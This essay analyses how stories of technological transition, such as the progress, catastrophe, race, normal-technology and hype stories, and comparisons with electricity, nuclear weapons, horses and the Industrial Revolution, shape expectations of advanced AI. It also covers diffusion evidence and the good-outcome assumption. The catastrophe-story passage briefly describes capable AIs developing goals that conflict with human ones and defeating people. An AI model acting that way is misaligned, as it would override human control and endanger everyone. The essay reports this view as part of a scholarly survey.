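# Stories of technological transition and what they lead people to expect of AI

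## What stories of technological transition are

A transition story is an account of technological change with a before, a period of upheaval and an after. People have told such stories about steam power, electricity and the internet, and now tell them about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or, if they mean something far beyond any human, superintelligence. Voters, investors and ministers need some picture of the "after" before anyone can observe it, so they build one largely from comparisons with things they already know.

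AI companies tell many of these stories themselves. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023 by the American AI developer Anthropic, compares the possible impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and adds, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025 with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character Anthropic intends for its model Claude, gave the company's mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

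The word "through" in that mission statement leads a reader to expect another side, as with a tunnel or an illness. "Safely" describes what Anthropic is trying to bring about, and the company does not promise that the world will get there in good shape. Altman sounds more certain. The singularity of his title is the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. By July 2026, Altman had moved the singularity from the near future into the present, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

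### Metaphor, frame, story and expectation

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that beliefs about the second carry over to the first. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of vaccine metaphors, summarizes the standard account by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which people understand a target, such as argument, by importing knowledge from a source, such as war. Someone who thinks of an argument as a war will assume the aim is to win. Because the import is selective, a metaphor can also hide parts of the target. *Is explaining more like showing or more like building?* gives the example of explaining as a kind of giving, which emphasizes the contact between two people but leaves out the work the listener has to do.

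Altman's opening uses two metaphors, an event horizon and a takeoff, that suggest rather different beliefs. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it comes back, so a reader who remembers that metaphor will think it is too late to choose. A takeoff has a pilot, a runway and normally a landing, so a reader who remembers it may well ask who is in control.

A frame is a choice of what to stress and what to leave out when describing an issue. Researchers most often cite the definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which people frame an issue by picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and giving them prominence, so that the audience is drawn towards a certain diagnosis, moral judgement or remedy. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* gives the example of describing COVID-19 as a war. Speakers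 who used that frame conveyed danger and urgency but left out the search for the virus's origin and the period of recovery. Frames can also be literal, as in "AI will speed up drug discovery" and "AI will put laboratory technicians out of work", which could both be true of the same laboratory.

Altman's essay has the before, upheaval and after of a transition story. In the before, people still die of disease and cannot easily go to space. The upheaval includes "whole classes of jobs going away". In the after, the world is much richer, and intelligence and energy are abundant. Altman also brings in a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would look at modern office work and see people with plenty of food playing games. The farmer lets readers see their own lives as the happy end of an earlier story. Many claims about AI are not transition stories. A forecast that next year's models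 will cost half as much to run isn't one, however accurate it turns out to be, because it contains no upheaval. A story of human extinction does qualify, because it has an after in which there are no people.

An expectation is a belief about the future that people act on now. A bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances from its past races, but there are no past superintelligences to base an estimate on. The sociologist Jens Beckert, quoted in *The sociology of expectations (and platform imaginaries)* (Carrigan, 2019), argues that under this kind of uncertainty expectations "cannot be probabilistic assessments of future states of the world". He sees them instead as ways of interpreting a situation, based on an imagined future and an imagined chain of causes. His claim seems too strong, because forecasters do put probabilities on AI milestones. A weaker version holds, because the probability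 a forecaster gives an event without precedent depends heavily on which picture of the future they started from.

The invented but typical sentence "AI is the new steam engine, and it will destroy jobs for a decade and then make everyone richer" contains a metaphor, a frame, a story and an expectation. The steam engine is the metaphor. A listener who believes that steam raised living standards will tend to believe the same of AI, although the speaker has given no reason to. If the speaker stated how the two are alike, that would be a historical comparison, which others could check. The frame is economic, so it covers jobs and incomes but leaves out accidents, surveillance and loss of human control. The story begins with today's jobs, continues through ten bad years and ends with general wealth. The expectation is that incomes will rise after about a decade, and a finance minister could act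 on it tomorrow by borrowing against the growth. The sentence would keep its frame, story and expectation if the steam engine were removed.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Some visions of the future spread well beyond the person who first described them, until ministries and companies plan around them. Scholars of science and technology call these sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009. According to *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, the term at first described how a nation's scientific projects fit its idea of itself. In a 2015 book, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about.

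*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws three features from this definition and looks for them in two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

- Imaginaries say what is desirable. Altman's line that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now" looks like a forecast, but on Barkett's reading it also presents whoever builds that future as acting for humanity rather than for a firm.
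- People perform them in public. An anonymous blogger could publish the same sentence to no effect. It counts for something when it comes from the head of the company that is building the system.
- They make one future look natural. Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", and a path has its destination before anyone sets foot on it. His phrase "deep learning worked" likewise leaves out everyone who chose that line of research and paid for it.

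Two essays may not amount to an imaginary by the standard of Jasanoff's own Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* states that technology companies such as IBM and Apple can have imaginaries, but that an individual cannot unless others adopt the vision and start working to make it real. Barkett concedes much of this, calling the essays evidence of an imaginary "in formation" and accepting that a close reading cannot show whether they persuaded audiences. A plainer explanation is that executives who need capital and friendly regulators have good reason to describe a grand and certain future. Barkett considers this explanation incomplete rather than wrong.

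Government policy is a better test, because states can back a vision with money and law. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as disruptive and inevitable, but based different political and economic plans on that view. An imaginary can also keep its name while its content changes. Konrad and Böhle, in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes*, describe how the Finnish state promoted "personalized medicine" from 2005 to 2015. Over that period, the future associated with the term shifted from better care for citizens towards economic prospects in health technology and data.

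An imaginary is therefore broader than a frame. The Harvard programme's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames and less tied to a single issue, and associates them with the exercise of state power. The word "desirable" in the definition makes the term somewhat hard to apply to AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev use "imaginary" for people who expect AI to kill everyone, an outcome those people plainly do not desire. This usage makes sense only if the vision is the future they want instead, in which governments halt or tightly control the technology in time.

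### Accuracy, belief and consequences

A transition story raises three questions: whether it is accurate, whether hearing it changes what people believe, and whether it changes what happens. Each needs its own kind of evidence, but writers on AI often answer one with evidence that bears on another.

Nuclear power shows how much the answers can differ. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that it would produce energy "too cheap to meter". The promise was wrong, but the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, has pointed out that it lasted because sceptics took it up and critics of nuclear power still use it. Altman echoed the phrase in 2025 when he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". Whether he is right depends on the cost of chips and electricity, not on Strauss's failure. But the history suggests that if AI does not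 become that cheap, the broken promise may hurt its reputation for a long time.

Analyzing a text shows what its writer did, but finding out what readers came to believe from it requires an experiment on readers. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* objects that claims about the power of metaphor rest largely on the analysis of language.

The consequences of these stories are harder still to establish. Dan Stanley, in *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI*, reports that a national leader signed one of the most significant acts regulating AI partly because he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film. If so, a story that nobody took for fact helped to change the law, and public opinion had little to do with it. But this is an anecdote about one man, and nobody can test what he would have done without seeing the film. Konrad and Böhle describe a broader pattern,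 in which promises about nanotechnology, graphene and synthetic biology drew researchers, firms and policymakers into those fields. Such promises can have an effect by influencing a few hundred people with budgets, even if everyone else ignores them.

### The main kinds of AI story

Five kinds of story account for most of what people now say about where AI is going.

In the progress story, technology and markets make life better, and the main danger is that fear or regulation will stop them. The investor Marc Andreessen told an extreme version of this story in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote its line "everything good is downstream of growth".

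The best-known statement of the catastrophe story is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that sufficiently capable AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that people would lose the conflict. They predict this only if someone builds such AIs, and they want an immediate halt to development.

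In the race story, rivals are building advanced AI, so it matters who builds it first. Askell and colleagues apply this story to companies when they write that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

The ordinary-technology story comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They group AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that transforms society as fast as people and organizations can change.

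In the hype story, the problem is the other stories. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that talk of thinking machines and coming utopias hides the companies and authorities that design these systems and decide how to use them.

These kinds of story mix freely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is a race and find it alarming, while Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which developers compete to be safest. Altman's essay is a progress story, but readers have interpreted it through other kinds. The blogger Zvi took the catastrophe view in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replying that "the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, took the hype view and said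 that many of Altman's statements resemble sales pitches.

Stanley notices that people behind the technology have promoted the progress and catastrophe stories at once, and that both stories present AI as a force of unsurpassed power on which its makers are the natural experts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead group people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as slow institutions, that stand between a capability and its effects. They associate seeing the potential but dismissing the bottlenecks with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. They put many AI chief executives in this group, but they themselves take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

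In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. The label also has critics among those who distrust grand stories. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) examines "normal" as rhetoric.

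The hype story differs from the others because it is mainly about the people who tell them. Rehak coined the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling anything digital AI, and cites a 2022 German report on public administration that found many projects described as AI used conventional software. That criticism is still valid, although some of Rehak's technical premises are now outdated, especially the claim that every existing system serves only a specific domain. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that promoters present fictions about AGI as factual knowledge, and that these fictions then attract investment. Because this argument is about belief and its consequences, it could be right even if AGI arrives on schedule.

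Much of the argument over whether these stories are accurate is about precedent. On The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), the host asked Narayanan to discuss whether AI is an "alien mind", even a new species, or something closer to earlier revolutionary technologies. Comparisons with steam or electricity are the best guide available if Narayanan is right that AI is closer to those technologies, but they are of very little use if it is a new species. If he is right, a good deal depends on which comparison people choose.

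## Which past change AI is compared with

People who use a historical comparison to forecast AI's future pick a past case, list features that AI shares with it, apply a conclusion from that case to AI, and ignore the remaining differences. "AI is the new electricity" is a widely used example. The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularized the phrase in a 2017 speech at Stanford, and by January 2020 a search for the exact words returned about 37,000 hits, according to *Engines of Power* (2021).

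Some people compare AI with electrification because both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread through the whole economy, keep improving and make other inventions more productive. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that when electricity and information technology arrived, growth at first ran below the rate of the preceding decades. Electricity also needed a grid and redesigned factories. People who make the comparison usually conclude that AI, too, will disappoint for a while before it brings large benefits. They overlook that a capable AI system may be able to help a firm reorganize around AI, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. That help could shorten the disappointing period to a few years.

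A difference between AI and an earlier technology matters when it breaks the link between the feature they share and the conclusion drawn from it. In *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?*, Anderson (2023) compares public reactions to the telegraph and to AI, and concedes that the telegraph mainly carried messages between people while AI does much more. This difference hardly matters for Anderson's subject, which is how the public responds to a new technology. Victorians hoped that the telegraph would bring peace between nations, and many also saw it as a defence against monopoly, until Western Union came to control all telegraphy in the United States. People could easily have the same hopes of AI and the same disappointment. But the difference would invalidate a forecast about jobs. Telegraph companies needed operators and many messenger boys, and a telegraph that did their work itself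 would have affected employment quite differently.

### Five comparisons

The table sets out what someone who relied on each comparison alone would expect.

| Past case | Speed | Control | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Decades, while firms reorganize | Many suppliers and users, under ordinary regulation | Tasks change and new occupations appear |
| Industrial Revolution | Generations, with a lasting rise in growth | Owners of machines first, with laws following late | Old trades collapse while industry hires |
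| Nuclear weapons | A few years from theory to use | A handful of states, through treaties and control of materials | Almost no effect |
| Horses and engines | A few decades once engines are cheaper | Whoever owns the engines | No role left that pays for its upkeep |
| Print, markets and bureaucracies | Gradual, with deep cultural effects | A contest between producers and distributors of information | Some clerical occupations disappear |

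Whether people compare AI with electricity or with nuclear weapons affects how they expect it to change military power. *Engines of Power* argues that much work on the military uses of AI treats it as a narrow advance, like the bomb or the aircraft carrier. Electricity strengthened armies indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive. A government that compares AI with electricity will therefore care about how widely its economy adopts AI, while one that compares it with the bomb will care about who develops it first.

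*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The features AI and nuclear technology share include civilian and military uses, dangers to whole societies, and rivalry between great powers. Scientists discovered fission in 1938 and tested the first bomb in 1945, so the comparison suggests that governments may have only a few years between learning that a technology is possible and having to deal with it. Several authors also use the comparison to identify what to control, treating advanced chips like uranium and plutonium, as a scarce physical input that states can count and withhold.

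Critics object that a nuclear weapon is a specific military device, whereas AI is software that private companies develop, that has uses across the economy, and that is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and helps people learn about AI by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for it. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but a much weaker defence of using it to forecast, because a forecast depends on the two technologies being alike.

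AI companies and their critics both compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that AI is transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor used the same comparison to argue against looking too far ahead. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The period is also a precedent for late regulation, since Britain had cotton mills for about sixty years before the Factory Act of 1833 created inspectors to visit them. How soon workers' living standards rose is disputed.

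Comparing workers to horses gives the most pessimistic view of work. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in the early 1980s. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960, although earlier inventions such as the railway had increased the demand for horses. People who use this comparison therefore expect machines to keep creating jobs only until a machine can do everything the worker does.

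In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI will become able to do every human task. Theahura has heard no convincing reason why it couldn't, and describes a way to automate the tasks that remain by paying people to record themselves doing them, then training AI on the recordings. Theahura concludes that if AI can do everything better than a person, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left.

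People would keep paid work even if AI outperformed them at every task, as long as AI capacity was scarce. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. The comparison with horses needs the further premise that machines become so cheap and plentiful that a person's work earns less than the person needs to live on. Engines did reach that point with horses. But people, unlike horses, can own shares and vote for subsidies, so even a complete loss of work would not determine what happened to them.

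In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with print, which gave people access to what others had written, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense what millions of people know. They reject comparisons with steam and electricity, as well as the idea of AI as an intelligent agent. In a market, for example, producers and buyers do not need to understand the whole economy, because a price compresses the relevant detail into one number and loses the rest. Large models, on this account, likewise produce useful but incomplete summaries of human culture, and can rearrange it.

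This comparison raises questions that the others leave out. Farrell and colleagues ask whether AI will make culture more uniform, as Max Weber feared bureaucracy would, or expose people to other ways of life, as John Stuart Mill hoped trade would. They expect conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, since each side profits when the other's contribution costs less. The precedents for labour are the clerks, typists and human "computers" whose occupations disappeared. Editors, peer review and libel law eventually moderated the effects of print, and deposit insurance moderated those of markets, but only because people worked for a long time to establish these safeguards.

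The argument is weakest in claiming that large models are fundamentally different from agents. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that artificial agents were possible in principle, but considered existing ones very far from human abilities. Programmers now routinely hand work to autonomous coding agents. A library catalogue can't do that work, and the more of it AI does, the less AI's effects on employment will resemble those of a catalogue. The cultural questions remain good ones either way. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they called it a scandal that the singularity, a "dream of the '90s", still shapes debate.

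### How long institutions would have

The choice of comparison greatly affects how quickly people expect change. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, doubling takes about 35 years, or most of a working life. At 30%, a rate some economists think advanced AI could make possible, it takes about 2.6 years, less than a typical parliamentary term.

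Suppose a new law takes seven years from the first proposal to full enforcement. If the economy grows 2% a year, it will be 15% larger by the time the law is fully enforced; at 30%, it will be more than six times as large. Britain took sixty years to appoint factory inspectors, and an economy growing 30% a year would fit sixty years of 2% growth into about four and a half years. Output is only a rough measure of social change, and an economy could double by building data centres while its schools and courts stayed much the same. But the people who write rules would still have far less time to notice problems and correct mistakes.

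Comparing AI with electricity suggests growth near 2% a year, because rich economies grew at roughly that rate per person while they electrified and later while they computerized. The Industrial Revolution can support either a similar figure or a much higher one. If the growth rate that followed it carries over, growth will be a few per cent a year. But growth in world output also rose roughly tenfold, from a small fraction of one per cent a year before industry to a few per cent afterwards, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 20% or 30%. The history doesn't show whether the rate or the increase will repeat.

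### Transformationalists and sceptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that most disagreement over the future of AI is of this kind. They set aside whether the outcome will be good and ask only why some people expect AI to transform society while others do not. "Transformationalists" believe that AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, while "sceptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak version, depending on how certain its members claim to be.

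- Strong transformationalists consider the transformation certain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but says that each gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang.
- Weak transformationalists consider it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes it depend on two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible.
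- Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but choose another curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, holds that anything subject to competition eventually levels off.
- Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over such long periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini find that weak transformationalists borrow more from strong transformationalists than they admit. Bostrom took his dates for human-level AI from surveys of experts. In one such survey, only 31% of the people approached answered, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. People who already believed in AGI may well have been the most likely to reply.

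Three questions divide the camps, and Fisher and Severini say none has a scientific answer. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognize it. The philosopher John Searle has long argued that it cannot exist outside biology. This is a philosophical question, but much of the practical dispute does not depend on it. A firm deciding whether to replace its accountants wants to know what a system can do, how reliably and at what cost, and it can find out without a theory of mind.

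Forecasters must also decide how far back and how far ahead to look. Some long-range forecasts have been embarrassingly wrong, predicting either too much growth or too little. In 1909 Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted one of his levelling curves to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini use such cases to show how much a forecaster assumes by choosing a particular curve. The cases also show that a forecast with a number and a date can be proved wrong, so it is more than an expression of the forecaster's temperament.

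The remaining question is whether innovation will outpace bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. In stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them. In a steady state, people overcome them as fast as they appear. In a singularity, each innovation makes the next one easier. They present this as a choice between exponential growth and something slower, which is a little misleading, because an economy growing at a constant 2% is already growing exponentially. The actual disagreement between the camps is about whether the growth rate will rise.

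Steady state, stagnation and singularity differ in how long output takes to double. In a steady state every doubling takes the same time, say 35 years. In stagnation each doubling takes longer than the last, and in a singularity each takes less time. If the first doubling took 35 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total (35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + ...) would never pass 70 years, so output would have to become infinite by then. Physical limits would prevent this, but it is the mathematical idea behind the word "singularity", and constant growth never produces it, even at 30% a year.

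Economists can measure whether the rate is rising or falling. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same progress takes ever more researchers. If AI reversed that trend, economists would eventually see it in the figures. Fisher and Severini seem right about the strong positions, since no finite set of data could prove that a transformation is certain or that all long-range forecasting is worthless. But they overstate their case about the near future. They require a transformationalist to show that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and someone who forecasts the next five years from what AI systems did this year doesn't need to show that.

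### Slow diffusion and faster research

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-developed case for expecting slow change. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the phrase to describe current AI, predict the foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat AI. They rely on an account of how technology affects society in which researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and then organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better method does not remove the limits on later stages.

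Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Among American doctors, 11% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The distinction still applies, although these figures are old by the standards of AI.

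Most recently, in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues conceded more about the technology than they had before, writing that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

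Software is a good place to test this view, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use, and compared them with similar developers. Autocomplete raised commits, the saved changes that make up a programmer's daily output, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

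A calculation shows how a large gain can shrink like this. Suppose that writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a program, and that people spend the rest on design, review and testing. If AI speeds up the writing by 180%, to 2.8 times its old speed, total time falls from 1 to 2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.79, and output rises by about 27%. Even if writing became instantaneous, output could rise by only 50%. The one-third share is invented, but there will be some limit on output as long as people do the remaining work at their old speed.

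Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a bottleneck in 300 million work events from 718 firms. AI assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but software output and employment did not change correspondingly. Where firms used agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

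These two studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism better than their timescale. A 30% rise in releases within a few years would be remarkable in most industries, and is much faster than electrification. The bottleneck may also be temporary. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve it, and an agent that could review code reliably would remove the ceiling in the calculation above.

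Evidence from inside an AI company suggests faster change. Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

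Much of the estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders cannot check all of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

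Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. They wrote in their guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt them. METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" also fits their argument that AI does best where success is easy to verify. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

But Anthropic is an organization as well as a laboratory, and its researchers also have to review code, run experiments and wait for results. If METR is right, AI has still sped up the company's final product, better models. That would mean at least one industry has got past its bottlenecks within about a year. AI development is an unusually favourable case, because its users are experts and it has no clinical trials to wait for. It is also where acceleration matters most to the argument, because Narayanan and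 Kapoor say that AI improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong. They expect external limits to hold even then, and in July Narayanan said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Both sides can learn more without waiting for AGI. If later tools close the gap between coding and releases while people still do the reviewing, organizations are adapting faster than the electricity comparison implies. If the gap closes because agents do the reviewing, the comparison with horses becomes harder to dismiss, at least for programmers.

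## The assumption that the transition ends well

However fast AI changes work, people could end up better or worse off for it. Most of the AI stories that executives and free-market commentators tell end well, and often the teller gives no reason for the ending. They are relying on the good-outcome assumption, the unargued premise that a transition leaves people better off in the end. If someone pressed them for a reason, most would probably give this argument:

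1. Major technologies of the past caused upheaval but left people better off.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. So AI will leave people better off, after a hard interval.

Schlott (2026) gives a current version of this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but answers that history is a helpful guide and that technology has made lives better. This argument depends on AI sharing whatever made earlier technologies good for people, but it leaves out what that was.

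### The long-run record

The best evidence for the argument is that people live much longer and eat much better than they used to. CSTA's *Technology has Vastly Improved our World* (2019), an article for computer science teachers, cites figures from Hans Rosling's book *Factfulness* showing that average life expectancy worldwide has risen from 31 years to 72, and that the share of undernourished people fell from 28% in 1970 to 11% in 2015. Even the descendants of people who lost their trades to machines now have vaccines and clean water. Many people also wrongly predicted that earlier machines would cause permanent mass unemployment.

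People can be optimistic about AI without knowing how it will help. Strain (2023) wrote for Project Syndicate that nobody could predict the specific changes, but that on the whole they would be for the better. Investors reason the same way when they buy a fund that holds the whole stock market. They can't say which companies will do well, but over long periods they have usually been right to expect a gain.

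Optimists can also explain why the gloomy forecasts failed. A City AM columnist argues in *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they've always been* that critics fix on one harm and fail to imagine how societies and markets will adapt. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, similarly argues that people have dealt with such concerns through policy without shutting down innovation. But some of that adaptation consisted of factory inspection, drug trials and seat-belt laws. Technology's good record includes the effects of these rules, so it can't show that AI will turn out well without new ones.

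The City AM columnist reports that a professor at MIT blurted out, "You can't prove it will always turn out well!" The columnist replied that so far it always has. Suppose that is true of ten major technologies. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of a bad outcome. The rule is crude because it treats AI as if it were like the earlier technologies. Even so, a perfect record of ten justifies optimism but leaves good reason to take precautions.

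The record of past transitions is no reassurance about extinction. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people would see a history without extinctions however dangerous technology was. In the Washington Examiner's *AI is going to be wonderful*, the columnist sets extinction aside as science fiction, while admitting that this is "quite an omission".

The same columnist writes that all previous technological advances "elevated the human condition". Whether that is true depends on which technologies and people one counts. After Eli Whitney built his cotton gin in 1793, growing cotton became far more profitable in the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Cheap cotton helped millions of people who bought shirts, but most of the people forced to grow it died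 enslaved, without the reward that is supposed to follow a hard transition.

### Who was better off, and when

"Better off" can describe the average person or everyone, and it can mean within ten years or within a hundred. In a 2009 article on what he called "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by a further 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845.

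Output per worker in 1900 was about 2.8 times its level in 1780, and the real wage was about 2.5 times its level. Someone who predicted in 1780 that machines would make British workers richer would have been right in the long run. But real wages grew by only about 0.2% a year for the first sixty years, before growth sped up, so someone who started work in a mill in 1780 would have seen them rise by about 6% over a thirty-year working life.

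Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted, and some doubt that there was much of one. Allen relied on wage data from Charles Feinstein, who concluded in 1998 that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in cities. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Gregory Clark's 2005 figures for building workers also rise faster than Feinstein's. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because estimates of real wages depend on estimates of what families paid for bread, rent and clothes. Even Lindert and Williamson found little improvement before about 1820, so on their figures the pause was shorter but still lasted for decades.

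Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf gave a different reason for optimism in 2019. They used contracts that paid workers by the year, and concluded that daily wages are misleading because people began working many more days a year. A family that earns a fifth more by working a fifth more days has more to spend, but most people wouldn't credit technology for the increase.

Wage data also don't measure living conditions. The statistician William Farr calculated that in 1841 life expectancy at birth was 45 years in largely rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. A labourer who moved to a city for better pay put his family's health at serious risk.

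The textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in the 1810s, near the middle of Allen's pause. The CSTA article dismisses them with the sentence "They were wrong." Passey (2026), in *Time to open our eyes about AI*, replies that owners used the new machinery to cut jobs and wages, that displaced workers had no safety net, and that the government responded by restricting collective bargaining. Both can be right if the machinery harmed the Luddites themselves but not their great-grandchildren.

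For AI, the reason the pause ended matters more than its exact length. In Allen's mainly economic explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital and so raised profits, owners reinvested them, and in time there was enough equipment for each worker's productivity and pay to rise. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give politics much more of the credit in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers formed unions, campaigned for the vote and pressed Parliament to regulate factories and clean up cities, while new industries such as railways created jobs that employers had to fill.

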